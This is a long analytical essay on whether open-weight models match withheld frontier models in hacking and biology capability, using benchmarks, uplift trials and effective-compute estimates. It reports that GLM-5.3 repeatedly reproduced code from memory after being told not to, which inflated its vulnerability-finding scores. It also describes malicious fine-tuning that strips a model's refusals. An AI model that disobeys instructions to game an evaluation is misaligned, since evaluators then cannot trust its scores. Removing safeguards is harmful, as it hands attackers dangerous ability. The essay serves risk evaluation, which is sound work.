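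Semgrep cautioned that the result covered one run, one dataset and one class of flaw. The comparison SC Media describes did not include Mythos, despite the joking title of Semgrep's blog post, "We have Mythos at home". The harness changed scores more than the choice of model did. In Semgrep's own harness, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53%. Opus 4.8 had scored no higher than 37% in Claude Code, so the harness added at least 16 points, compared with GLM-5.2's 2-point lead over Opus 4.6.

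Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media that "detection was never the party trick". In his view, Mythos stood out because it could turn a suspicion into a working exploit at scale, and no open model was close to doing that. This was a fair summary in early summer, and it gained support within weeks when Kimi K3 failed to complete a single attack on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 made it less accurate in August.

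### What outside testers found

Z.ai had compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, the weaker model from April, and found a much smaller gap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Based on this evidence, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

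These scores count only complete attacks, which GLM-5.3 achieved in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. Anthropic could also run both models itself, as a parity test requires. GLM-5.3's shortfall is 1.5 points, with an upper bound of about 5 points if attempts are independent, which is well inside a 10-point margin. But both scores are low, so the gap is larger as a proportion. GLM-5.3 built 89% as many exploits as Mythos Preview, and the data are compatible with a true figure as low as 66%. If testers had required at least 80% as many, the result would be inconclusive.

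The attempts are not really independent, either. The 410 attempts come to ten for each of the 41 flaws, so GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws that it exploited every time, and Mythos Preview's 56 from as few as six. Only flaw-by-flaw results would show whether the two models exploited the same flaws.

Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks of its own, on which a model succeeded if it took full control of a program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3, 6% for Mythos, and 0% for the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test shows that GLM-5.3 can do something the other open models could not, but there were too few successes to establish whether it is as good as Mythos.

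Researchers at Anthropic also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is close to the demonstration thezvi asked for in April, since nobody had announced the flaws beforehand. However, experts were working with the model, and the experiment did not compare the time and money GLM-5.3 took with what Mythos Preview would have needed.

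Tom's Hardware was sceptical about the report, noting that Anthropic sells closed models, was considering a stock market listing and had been calling for regulation. Anthropic does stand to gain if governments worry about open rivals, but the finding also weakens its original case for withholding Mythos Preview, so its interests are mixed.

CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. According to The Straits Times, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

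GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests of longer attacks, completing three of 13 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar pattern of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This suggests that GLM-5.3 may be as much as eight months behind closed models on long operations.

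Irregular also found a reason to distrust scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice a change without understanding why it is dangerous. The remembered code gave an early clue in some runs and only supported a conclusion the model had already reached in others, so the 80% is not the share of successes that were false.

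In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Irregular acknowledges that closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3's scores are more inflated than those of Mythos. But CyberGym uses known flaws in public software, and the fixes are public too, so two models could score alike because both have seen much of the same code. Testing models on unpublished software, like that used in many companies and factories, would be harder and more relevant.

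### "By all measures"

Just over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. In a passage he quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he reasoned that "by all measures" GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that Mythos set, and that there was little public sign that much had changed. He was writing about the Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, so the right comparison is with Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5.

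| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 54.4% (Z.ai) | 57.2% (CAISI) |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program (Anthropic's own tasks) | 4% | 6% |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 160 | 165 |

GLM-5.3 is slightly behind Mythos Preview on all four measures. The scores in the first row come from two testers, and GLM-5.2's score changed by 3 points between two CAISI reports, so a gap of 2.8 points means little. Each of the other gaps could also be noise. Four small gaps in the same direction suggest that GLM-5.3 is slightly weaker, although two of the rows come from the same benchmark. Lambert's claim is roughly right about Mythos Preview, but "by all measures" is too strong. Z.ai's own figures show that the claim would have been wrong if he had meant Mythos 5.

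Epoch AI seemed to contradict him in October. Using Epoch's cyber index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index limited to cybersecurity benchmarks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 behind the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months. Epoch did not match it with any single model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. The newsletter doesn't give a score for Mythos 5.

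Epoch counted the months back from October, when it published the comparison, rather than from August, when GLM-5.3 came out. The first closed model to score at least 160 was one of the two from April. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, 6.5 months before the newsletter of 23 October but only 4.2 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The second figure is almost the same as CAISI's four months, so the two organisations largely agree on how strong GLM-5.3 is, and most of the apparent difference comes from the dates they counted from.

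Epoch's starting date is useful to a defender who wants to know how old the best freely available hacking ability is today. CAISI's starting date shows how quickly an open developer reached a given level. The lag measured from either date can be correct even while GLM-5.3 is still 5 points short of Mythos Preview.

How much a 5-point difference matters to an attacker depends on the task. If the cyber benchmarks have slopes like those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI in the general index, Mythos Preview would score between 60% and 74% on a test where GLM-5.3 scores 50%. That gap of 10 to 24 points would fail a parity test with a 10-point margin, or at best fall exactly on the margin. But the index scores are uncertain, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some are based on only a few tests, so the index can neither establish parity nor rule it out.

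Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Open models can trail that frontier by half a year and still have nearly reached the April Mythos. Much of the disagreement between Lambert and his critics came from treating these two claims as incompatible.

### Epoch's Firefox study

Epoch also tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack real software. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security repair before most users receive the update that contains it. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can read the repair and work out which flaw it fixes while users' browsers are still vulnerable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For one release, an attacker could have copied files from a user's computer just by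 getting the user to visit a malicious website.

The study used current flaws in a browser that people use, which answers the objection that ExploitBench is artificial. Its result also fits the view that the scarce skill was building exploits rather than finding flaws, since the published repair shows where the flaw is. A criminal group can easily afford $1,000, and a defender can't assume that only governments have time to read each repair.

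Epoch's result is weaker evidence of parity because it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. In a similar earlier test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic counted exploits that run an attacker's code, which is different from reading a user's files, while Epoch counted releases for which an exploit worked.

Anthropic also found that its public models could build exploits from patches with their safeguards switched off, though fewer than Mythos Preview. Success on some patches therefore doesn't show that a model is as strong as Mythos Preview, and testers would need the success rate to tell. But the study shows that open models had become capable enough to matter to Firefox users, whether or not they had reached Mythos.

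### Can harm show that parity was reached?

Lambert argued that those who feared open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented damage, and that no such damage had followed GLM-5.3's release. Then, in the last week or so of October, security researchers and companies disclosed a series of critical flaws, including in GitLab, a widely used platform for storing and managing code, and people began to call the month "Black October". On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

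The next day Lambert published his second thoughts. He still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and stressed that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software, and that he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had discussed the risk reasonably. He also defended part of his view by noting that an attacker using Epoch's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the website, so finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm.

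The quiet September and the bad October are both weak evidence about whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an observer initially gives parity a 50% chance. She expects a visible wave of attacks within two months with 30% probability if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and with 20% probability if it is somewhat weaker. If no wave comes, her probability of parity falls to 47%. If one does, it rises to 60%. She learns little either way, because the chance of a wave is similar whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview or is somewhat weaker.

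The predictions are close because criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in months later or never announce it. They are also close because a model somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview can do a lot of damage, as the break-ins in Uren's column showed.

A surge in disclosed flaws is especially hard to interpret. When a maintainer announces a flaw, a repair is usually ready or on the way, so more disclosures may mean that defenders are using AI well. Lambert points to a chart showing that disclosures were already rising exponentially, so it is difficult to separate the effect of one release from the trend. Attackers and defenders could also have used other models. Connecting the Binance theft to GLM-5.3 would require evidence of which model the thieves used, and the developer would have no records if they ran it on their own computers.

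Lambert reasons that an open Mythos would have done no great harm in April, because GLM-5.3 equals Mythos and did no great harm. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion still wouldn't follow. Project Glasswing's partners had been finding flaws with Mythos Preview since April, so some of what an open Mythos could have exploited then was no longer there for GLM-5.3 to exploit in September. If that head start worked, September was calm partly because Mythos had been withheld.

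The same difficulty applies to people who predicted disaster. Lambert quotes Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be an actual disaster. If GLM-5.3 is a little weaker than Mythos Preview and arrived after months of repairs, the lack of a disaster does not refute him. But then almost no outcome of GLM-5.3's release could have refuted him, and he could not fairly cite a bad October as confirmation.

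Harm is still worth tracking because it helps show how much risk an open model adds, which is the question parity is supposed to help answer. Investigators could measure the time between a repair becoming public and the first attacks on the flaw it fixes, then compare the months before and after 28 August. Epoch's study suggests that this interval should shrink if criminals are using GLM-5.3 to read Firefox's repairs. A shorter interval would be evidence that the open model had made attackers more capable, but it would not show whether Mythos Preview would have made them even more capable.

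## Biology tests and fine-tuned open models

It is harder to tell whether open models have caught up in biology than in hacking. A hacking test can give a clear result, because the exploit either works or fails. The only complete test of a model's help with biological weapons would be to make one, so evaluators test harmless skills that such a project would also need, then have to judge how much those skills matter. The comparison in biology is still important, because Anthropic restricts its models' help with biology research as well as with hacking.

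### Testing skills without building anything

Question sets are the most common kind of test. Several of the best known come from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnology. Specialists write questions about laboratory work, many of them about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The questions partly test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn in the lab and seldom write down.

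In most of these sets, the model is given four to ten statements and must pick out all the true ones, with no credit for a partly correct answer. Guessing rarely works, because ten statements allow more than 1,000 answers. The questions are hard for experts too. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), virologists scored only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities in the Virology Capabilities Test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

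Beating the experts in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is less impressive than it sounds, because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models or consult colleagues, though they could use any other resource. At work, they could spend days on a problem and ask colleagues for help.

Other tests require the model to produce something. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tasks in which a model writes complete instructions for a laboratory procedure. The institute grades the instructions out of ten and has checked some of them in a laboratory. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three computer-based tasks, such as writing code to operate laboratory robots. Every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three.

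### Tests that have run out of room

The most recent published scores for open models come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with the company's first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection ran 13 open models three times each on four of SecureBio's question sets. The table gives the results for two of them, Beam and Kimi K3.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Beam | Kimi K3 |
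|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 60.0% |

All 13 models beat the experts on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, so beating experts no longer distinguishes one open model from another. Whether Beam and Kimi K3 look equal also depends on the test, since Kimi K3 is about 10 points ahead on the first two tests and slightly behind on the others.

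The pathogen test shows the clearest signs of saturation. Five models from five developers scored between 60% and 61%. Scores can stop rising well below 100%, because a model loses the whole question if it disagrees with one doubtful entry in the answer key. The models may instead have learned the same published material and lack the same unpublished knowledge. Testing a withheld model would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored 61%, the test would probably be saturated, and if it scored 80%, the open models would be well behind. Reflection tested only open models, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

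The pathogen test is also too small to separate models reliably. The best and worst of the 13 models scored 12.7 points apart, but with 100 questions the standard error of that difference could be as large as 7 points, so even this gap might not be statistically significant. The group included gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had released 15 months earlier, so a tie on this test is very weak evidence of parity.

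One *ABC-Bench* task is more clearly saturated. Three open models solved it in every attempt that Reflection scored, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten versions at least once. The best average score on a harder task from the same set was 46%, which leaves room for improvement, but that task also has only ten versions, and other AI models grade the answers.

The UK AI Security Institute keeps its questions private, but they can still become too easy. Experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions, and by October 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or about 83%. A much stronger model could score at most about 17 points more.

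World-Class Biology has the most room for improvement of the four question sets, with a best score of 47.9%. Models write free-form answers, and in Reflection's tests three open models graded them against an expert's notes. One of the three was Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of the winning model. A parity test should use grading models with no connection to either side and have experts check a sample of the grades.

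### OpenAI's attempt to bring out the worst in its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025) is the fullest published comparison of this kind. As OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues used a method they called malicious fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. It still did about as well on general benchmarks. They then trained one version on biology questions with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They didn't release either version.

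OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss was no better than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it was presumably below that level too. OpenAI therefore wanted to show that its model was no better than o3, whereas a parity test checks whether an open model is at least as good as the reference.

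On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. Compared with open models, gpt-oss was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory instructions, and within noise of all three open models on long written answers. It was clearly ahead of them only on TroubleshootingBench, a new test OpenAI built from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that could not be found online.

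SecureBio's tests gave similar results. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The lead over DeepSeek is uncertain because the virology test had only 101 questions, so the standard error of a difference on that test alone could be as large as 7 points. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

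Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. That test was too hard for both gpt-oss and o3, so their equal results are not evidence that they are equally capable. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which more practice on hacking challenges did not fix.

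OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model. The testing was a serious effort for its time. Few developers had published anything comparable, and OpenAI did its best to show that its own model could be dangerous.

The study also can't show how close the open models of the day had come to o3. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the three open rivals, and a fine-tuned DeepSeek or Kimi might have scored higher. This choice made the release decision more cautious, because it exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available.

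Another limitation is that the study used o3 as the reference, although OpenAI was already treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A model that matched o3 could have been far behind ChatGPT Agent, and the study did not compare them. It also described many results as "comparable" or "within noise" without setting a numerical margin.

OpenAI received feedback from SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR, the researcher Daniel Kang and others. It thanks them in the paper but does not record their objections, so readers can't tell which criticisms it accepted. The paper's list of limitations is OpenAI's own and includes the small, incomplete training data, the simple tools, and the risk that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level.

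### A release-day score is a floor

On a test requiring long answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated for human experts. The first score alone would have made the model look harmless, although it had most of the ability before the fine-tuning.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. An open model's score on release day is therefore a minimum, because later versions can only add to what attackers have.

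If an open model falls short of the withheld one when first tested, the finding is provisional until somebody has made a serious attempt to improve the open model. Testers shouldn't assume that the attempt would succeed. OpenAI's fine-tuning made a large difference to some biology scores and almost none to hacking scores, so testers have to measure how much a model can improve at each skill.

Testers also need to decide how to modify the withheld model. If its developer is considering opening it to more paying customers, testers should switch off its refusals, to represent a successful jailbreak, and compare it with a fine-tuned open model. Customers won't have the weights, so they can't fine-tune the withheld model freely. If the developer is considering publishing the weights, testers should fine-tune both models, because attackers will be able to do the same. Fine-tuning only the open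 model would understate what the release would add.

Reflection's biology scores are all lower bounds on capability, because the company did no malicious fine-tuning for those tests. Its report also gives refusal rates for high-risk biology requests on the benchmark *BioTIER* (2026). Beam refused 65%, gpt-oss-120b 61% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 77%, while none of the other ten models refused more than 36%. These differences matter to people who use the models as released, but a parity test should ignore them because an attacker can remove the refusals.

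### Knowledge that a model never learned

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for dangerous material it has learned. A developer can also try to keep the model from learning that material by removing it from the training data. Two models could then score the same on a general index but differ greatly in biology, because few of the index's questions depend on the missing material.

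Filtered training data is a problem for the rule in which an open model's general score triggers the expensive tests. If the open model's data was filtered, the rule might only lead to an unnecessary biology test. The problem is more serious if the withheld model's data was filtered, because an open model trained on unfiltered data could equal it in biology while trailing it by 15 points on the index, and nobody would run the test. The developer of a filtered model should therefore test open models in biology regularly, whatever their general scores.

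The evidence on how well filtering works is mixed. OpenAI removed hazardous biology material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, whose training data was not reduced in the same way, was about as good on general benchmarks. When Wallace and colleagues removed both models' refusals and compared them on biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no substantial difference.

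Casper and colleagues describe other experiments in which filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They suggest that the results may depend on details of the method, and that removing an entire field of science protects more durably than removing a niche topic. One filter that worked used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. Developers often don't publish how much they filtered, so an outsider who sees a low biology score may not know whether the model is weak overall or wasn't trained on the relevant data.

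Restoring the missing ability is harder than removing refusals, because the model has to acquire knowledge it doesn't have. Wallace and colleagues thought that further pretraining on the removed material might gain more than the fine-tuning they tried, though their o4-mini comparison suggested there would be no quick gains. A web browser can also supply some of the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this difficult and expensive.

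Testers should therefore record how much effort it takes to restore the skill. If a filtered open model matches the withheld one only after a team of specialists has spent months on it, the withheld model is still useful to an attacker without such a team, though it may offer little to a government laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

Question sets test the model alone, but the fear is about a person using it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five standard tasks, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

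In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have either lowered or raised the success rate.

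The range is so wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, even though the researchers had chosen the models for their strong benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert knows what to ask and notices a bad answer, while a novice may do neither. Two models with equal scores on questions written by experts could therefore differ a lot in how well they help a novice.

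The UK AI Security Institute found a much larger effect on written work. Non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory instructions had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. The range was 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit is clear. The two results are compatible because carrying out a plan takes practice as well as good instructions.

Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI. Comparing two models is harder, because the difference is probably smaller. The interval from their trial is compatible both with a model that didn't help novices at all and with one that made success 2.5 times as likely. Showing that two models were equal would require a much larger trial.

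A 10-point margin is too wide for testing whether the models of 2025 were better than a search engine. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's 6.6%, and the upper confidence bound on its advantage was about 5 points. A test with that margin would therefore find the models no better, even though a 5-point gain would mean about three quarters more successful novices.

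Suppose 6% of novices succeeded with either model, and testers would accept an open model that was up to 3 percentage points worse. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the open model was within that margin, they would need about 775 people using each model, ten times as many in total as Hong and colleagues recruited. Measuring how far each person gets, as testers do on a cyber range, would use more of the data than counting only successes. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Testers would still have to decide which steps matter to an attacker.

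Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial for its November release. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group working without AI. The task was also so hard that almost everyone failed, which makes models look alike just as an easy test does. Two of ten Kimi users scored above zero, but the true share of users who would do so could plausibly be as high as 56%.

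The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer should be equally cautious about claiming parity in biology, and should keep the restriction until a test that could have found a difference fails to find one. That might take a long time, so in the meantime it makes sense to give more biologists monitored access to the withheld model instead of declaring parity on weak evidence.

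## Comparing effective compute

The hacking and biology tests are slow, need specialists, and can only include a withheld model if its developer cooperates. Comparing how much computing went into training each model takes much less work. By this measure, open models catch up when somebody trains one with computing equivalent to the withheld model's. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as equivalent.

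### What the measure counts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The figures are so large that researchers write them in shorthand, with 5e26 meaning 5 followed by 26 zeros. Most estimates cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use this approximation:

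training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Outsiders can sometimes find or estimate these numbers. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) puts the pretraining text at 27 trillion tokens. If the model used, say, 40 billion parameters for each token (many large models use only some of their parameters at a time), its pretraining took about 6.5e24 operations.

Training methods and data also improve, so a newer model can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual way of allowing for this:

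effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

If a new method needs a quarter of the operations, its factor is 4, and a run of 1e25 operations using it counts as 4e25. For a parity decision, the methods used to train the withheld model would have a factor of 1. If methods improved sixfold every year, a model trained two years later would have a factor of 36.

One advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before release without building an exploit or working with a pathogen. Outsiders can sometimes estimate it from the size of a company's data centre. The comparison also avoids arguments about harnesses and token limits. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks, but this does not make a small training run large.

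### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. The study covered only pretraining, so it left out the later training that teaches models to reason, write software or use tools.

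*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used benchmark scores instead, combined into one capability scale. Its method assumes that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated an average k of 0.168 from groups of models that shared the same methods but differed in size. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency factor is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

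That figure depends on three groups of four models, all from Meta's Llama series. The Llama 2 group gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 group gives 20. The full range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes frontier progress, which is how much the best models would improve if compute stopped growing, from catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is often easier because followers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of stronger models.

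MIRI's estimates are the most relevant because parity is a question about catching up, but they are very noisy. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. It fell by a factor of about 2 per year at one score and 30,000 at another, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. Overall, MIRI expected a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

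The factor of 30,000 comes partly from a single model. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Training methods had not improved tenfold in a week, so xAI had probably used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Even without Grok 3, the factor at that score is about 3,000.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that Grok 3 and a large Llama model were responsible for most of MIRI's result. When MIRI removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he was wrong about this. He still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers have become better at tuning models to benchmarks, but he agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catching up. MIRI predicted that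 matching one particular DeepSeek model a year later would take 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less.

Shah also suggested estimating separately how fast developers catch up with inefficient models and with efficient ones. An open model could appear to have caught up much sooner if the reference model came from a developer that used compute inefficiently. For example, in figures Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier, with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 was still 1.8 points behind GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and used about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch describes its compute figures for both closed models as speculative.

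### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a withheld model with 5e26 operations, and a year later another company trains an open model with 5e25. The open model uses a tenth of the compute, so its methods must be ten times as efficient for the two to have equal effective compute.

| Yearly efficiency factor | Source of the factor | Open model's effective compute | Share of the withheld model's compute | Months until a 5e25 run would match |
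|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1.5e26 | 30% | 25 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3e26 | 60% | 15 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 8e26 | 160% | 10 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 3e27 | 600% | 7 |

The open model has caught up under the two higher factors, by a wide margin in the last row, but not under the two lower ones. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both the threefold and sixfold estimates, reviewed the literature in his Epoch newsletter defining effective compute. His best guess was 10 times a year, which would make the two models exactly equal. His 80% range, from 2 to 50, puts the open model's effective compute between 1e26 and 2.5e27.

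More data would narrow this range, but the withheld model's training compute is often uncertain too. If it were 2.5e26 instead of 5e26, the open model would need methods only five times as efficient, so the sixfold estimate would be enough.

It is also hard to tell how much a shortfall in effective compute matters. In the second row, the open model has 40% less than the withheld one. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the expected difference in capability is 0.168 × ln(1 / 0.6), or about 0.09, compared with 0.14 between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. A parity margin set in operations would therefore have to be very wide to correspond to a modest difference in ability, and nobody knows what difference in hacking skill it would allow.

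### One factor for every developer

The table assumes that methods improve at the same rate for everyone. Ho acknowledges that his 2024 paper made this assumption and that it is clearly false, since some companies have better methods and data than others. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting it could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

In Epoch's May data, two open models released within two weeks of each other in summer 2025 used almost the same compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on the index and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, but the five-point gap equals about four months of progress by the best models.

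A withheld model usually comes from a leading company, whose methods may be a year or more ahead of those available to an open developer. The open developer in the example might therefore only now be using methods that the withheld model's developer already had when it trained the model. The open developer's efficiency factor would then be close to 1, and its effective compute would be about a tenth of the withheld model's.

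Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 1e15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. If efficiency gains generally grow with scale, a factor measured on the largest runs will overstate the effective compute of an open model trained with a tenth of the compute. The evidence for this is limited, because the experiments stopped at about 1e18 operations, and large training runs now use millions of times more.

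### What the measure leaves out

Closed developers have far more computing power than open ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert wrote that he was surprised closed models' lead over open ones had not grown despite this advantage. Ho thinks the lead has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has too. Both could be right, but factors other than pretraining compute also affect the lead.

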